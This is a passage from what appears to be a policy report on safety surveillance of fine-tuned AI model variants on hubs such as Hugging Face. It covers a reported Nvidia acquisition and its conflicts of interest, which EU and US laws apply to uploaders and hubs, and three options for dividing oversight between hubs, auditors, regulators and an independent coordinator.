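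The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has far more legal power. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, fine them and make them withdraw a model. But these powers depend on somebody being legally responsible for the model, and EU rules make very few people responsible for a variant.

An international centre would make most sense for things that every hub needs but none should own, such as shared event terms and a list of hashes of abusive files. One reason is that Civitai models have reappeared on Hugging Face. Another is that no American or European body can expect to supervise ModelScope, a large Chinese hub that Alibaba started. Toh and Jain propose an international standards body for access to AI, modelled on the one that sets the internet's technical rules. The Uppsala centre is a limited precedent because it collects reports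 from national centres that already existed or that countries agreed to create. Few countries have an equivalent for AI, so an international centre set up now would have little to collect.

### What Nvidia's purchase would change

On September 3, 2026, Huang announced that Nvidia, the chipmaker he leads, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Until the deal closes, Hugging Face remains a separate company, although Nvidia already owns a stake.

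Hugging Face has never been a disinterested judge of uploads, but Nvidia's purchase would add several conflicts of interest. By Huang's account, Nvidia is the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. The hub would therefore have to handle complaints about its owner's models, models from its owner's competitors, and versions that people have adapted to run on rival chips. If testers found the same fault in an Nvidia model and a competitor's, the hub might put a warning on the competitor's within a day and on Nvidia's after three weeks. There might be an innocent explanation for the difference, but outsiders would have no way to check it.

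Nvidia also benefits when people run more models, since most run on its chips. According to the automated summary in secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), Nvidia's filing with the US financial regulator lists government restrictions on open models as a business risk. A surveillance system that found a lot of harm would strengthen the case for such restrictions.

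Nvidia's public promises don't cover any of this. Huang says that the hub will stay open to every model builder, that it will support other companies' chips and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks the promises, finds the first two in the company's filing but attributes the last only to Huang. All three concern access, so a hub could keep them and still handle complaints about its owner's models badly. An executive's promises may also lapse when the executive leaves. Huang left his post in November and was back by December 1, but in the meantime an interim chief executive who had not made the promises was in charge of the deal.

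However, Huang says that Nvidia's engineers can help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation, and a company that can spend $12.93 billion can afford to test every upload. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters that the deal would spread power in AI more widely, because most of it now lies with companies that sell access to closed models, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. He may be right about the market, but that has little bearing on who should judge a complaint.

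The purchase does create an opportunity for outside oversight. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Competition authorities sometimes approve a merger on conditions. They could require Hugging Face to apply the same rules to Nvidia's models and competitors' models when it restricts or removes them, and to let an outside body check that it does. This would be within their remit because unfair removals would harm competitors, but a general duty to look for dangerous models probably would not be.

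### Which laws reach a variant

Several new laws require companies to report serious AI incidents, but almost none apply to a person who uploads a variant. The law that applies most clearly to a hub is a general one about online services.

| Law | Who has duties | What they must do | Uploader of a variant | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring | Report serious incidents within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for major disruption of infrastructure | Only if they offer it for such a use | Not for hosting |
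| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of those models | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Only after a very large modification | Not for hosting |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Those who supply or use banned systems | Stop; the ban adds no duty to report | Possibly | Unclear |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online hosts | Handle notices of illegal content; promptly tell police about suspected threats to life | No | Yes |
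| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | Not for hosting |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report critical incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | No | Not for hosting |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Have an independent audit every year, from 2028 | No | Not for hosting |

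The EU's incident rules for high-risk systems will have little effect for some time, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates. After that, somebody who turns a hub model into a program for screening job applicants could become its legal provider and have to report incidents, while somebody who uploads the same weights as a general chat model would not have this duty.

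The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a person who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and someone else trains the whole model further on 100 million. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so this second person has used about 1/150,000 of the original computation and would need 50,000 times as much to reach the threshold. Merging models, compressing them or removing their refusals usually takes even less computation.

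The rule reasonably spares hobbyists from paperwork meant for large companies, but it is a poor guide to danger because a person can remove a model's refusals with very little computation. The original developer keeps its duties, but they mostly concern its own model. A voluntary EU code of practice asks developers of the most powerful models to make it easy for people who modify those models to report serious incidents. This is useful, but it depends on those people wanting to report.

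The ban on nudification apps began to apply on December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The AI Act's bans apply to AI systems. The Act distinguishes these from models, which need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. A Space that undresses people in photographs is therefore a much clearer target than the add-on file it uses. Regulators or courts will have to decide how far the ban extends to the file and whether the company whose servers run the Space shares responsibility.

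The Digital Services Act is the most useful of these laws for a hub because it applies to companies that host what other people upload. A host must give people an easy way to report illegal content, and it must give the uploader reasons when it removes something. It can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. The Act prevents governments from requiring a host to monitor everything, but a hub can choose to test uploads without losing its protection for doing so. It must still act on any illegal material it finds.

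Much of the harm a surveillance system would look for is legal, so the Digital Services Act would not apply to it. The Act's stricter duties, including yearly risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, hopes for 100 million, but nearly half of them would have to be in the EU to reach the threshold, although the legal count can include visitors without accounts.

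American state laws target the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53 counts only the computation a developer used itself, so fine-tuning somebody else's huge model does not make a person a frontier developer. The law's critical incidents are also extreme, and include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Members of the public may also report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is probably the only official channel in these state laws that a hub user could try. The New York law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois as the first that any state has required. Nvidia could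 fall under these laws if it trains a large enough model, but owning a hub would not make it responsible for reporting on other people's uploads.

Under the federal Take It Down Act, platforms that receive a valid request must remove intimate pictures published without consent within 48 hours of the request. The law does not cover the models that can make such pictures.

In the invented Alder-Home case, where a variant recommended mixing bleach with vinegar, none of these laws would have required a report. Household advice is not a high-risk use, the fine-tuning was small, and bad cleaning advice is not illegal content. If the uploader had been anonymous, a regulator might not have known whom to ask.

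### Three ways to divide the work

| Function | Hub with an outside auditor | Public regulator | Independent coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Hub | Regulator | Coordinator |
| Holding usage data | Hub | Hub and hosting companies, which must share it | Hub and hosting companies, which share totals |
| Analysing | Hub | Regulator | Coordinator |
| Testing | Hub | Hub, on the regulator's orders | Hub tests routinely; coordinator investigates signals |
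| Ordering action | Hub | Regulator | Hub, which must answer the coordinator in public |
| Publishing | Hub and auditor | Regulator | Coordinator |

The quickest arrangement would leave all the surveillance with the hub and add an auditor, who would re-examine a random sample of the cases the hub had closed without acting. If the auditor checked 300 cases and found no mistakes, the true share of mistakes would probably be below 1%. The hub would choose and pay its own auditor, which could compromise the auditor's independence. A fixed contract of several years, with a right to publish, would help. The auditor would also see only the complaints that reached the hub's files, so a hub with a confusing form would receive few complaints and could still have an excellent record on them. The auditor should therefore also submit test reports without warning and measure how many the hub handles properly.

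A public regulator with legal powers is the option closest to drug safety surveillance. Of the three options, only it could overrule a hub or make a hosting company hand over its figures, and it could also charge a compulsory fee. The strongest objection is the burden on small developers. If registering a variant and updating its file took 20 hours, the roughly 910,000 models added each year would require 18 million hours of work, nearly all of it for models that hardly anybody uses. Even a threshold based on downloads could burden small developers, since a student's compressed copy of a popular model can pass a million downloads in two weeks.

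The duties should fall on hubs and on companies that run models for many customers. They would report incidents, supply usage totals and carry out tests. An uploader would only have to identify the parent model and either answer questions about a fault or accept a warning label. This would work for the large hubs, although some uploaders would move to a hub in a country without such a law.

Privacy is a harder problem for a regulator. Download logs can show who has obtained a model without refusals, a companion chatbot or a model that gives advice about abortion. A government that collected them for safety could later use them for other purposes. The regulator doesn't need names to calculate a rate, so the law should let it collect only totals, as Sentinel does with health records. Even a total could identify someone if a variant has only a handful of users, but a range such as "under 200"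 would be enough in those cases. A court could still order the hub to produce its own logs, and the only dependable protection is for the hub to delete them after a short period. Deleting them would make it harder to notify people who had downloaded a faulty model, which is another reason to have programs on users' own computers check models against a public list of hashes.

In the third arrangement, a coordinator like CERT/CC would receive the reports, look for signals and investigate them. The hub would keep its files and logs, run routine tests and decide what to do. If the coordinator recommended a warning or removal, the hub would have to agree or publish its reasons for refusing within a fixed time, perhaps two days for urgent cases and two weeks for others.

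This would separate the body that receives reports from the one that can punish, as NASA's reporting system for pilots does. Uploaders might be more willing to report a fault in their own model to a coordinator than to a company that could delete the model. The arrangement would also deal with most of the Nvidia problem, since Nvidia's employees would not decide which complaints about its models to investigate.

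The coordinator's weakness is that a hub could ignore it, and Hugging Face has already left some detailed complaints from journalists unanswered. Public deadlines would make silence more embarrassing but wouldn't always get a response. The EU's Digital Services Act helps somewhat, because it lets a national authority name an expert organization as a "trusted flagger", and platforms must then give priority to its notices about illegal content. The organization has to be independent of the platforms, so a coordinator that took most of its money from one hub might not qualify. It would do better to combine some public money with fees from several hubs and hosting companies, under contracts of at least five years.

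The coordinator is the best of the three to start with. It needs no new law, it could begin with one hub and a few staff, and a university or an existing security center could house it. Legislators could later add duties for hubs that refuse to take part, based on real cases the coordinator has handled. From the first day, the coordinator should refer cases involving sexual images of children or credible threats to life to the police or the legally authorized hotline rather than investigate them itself.
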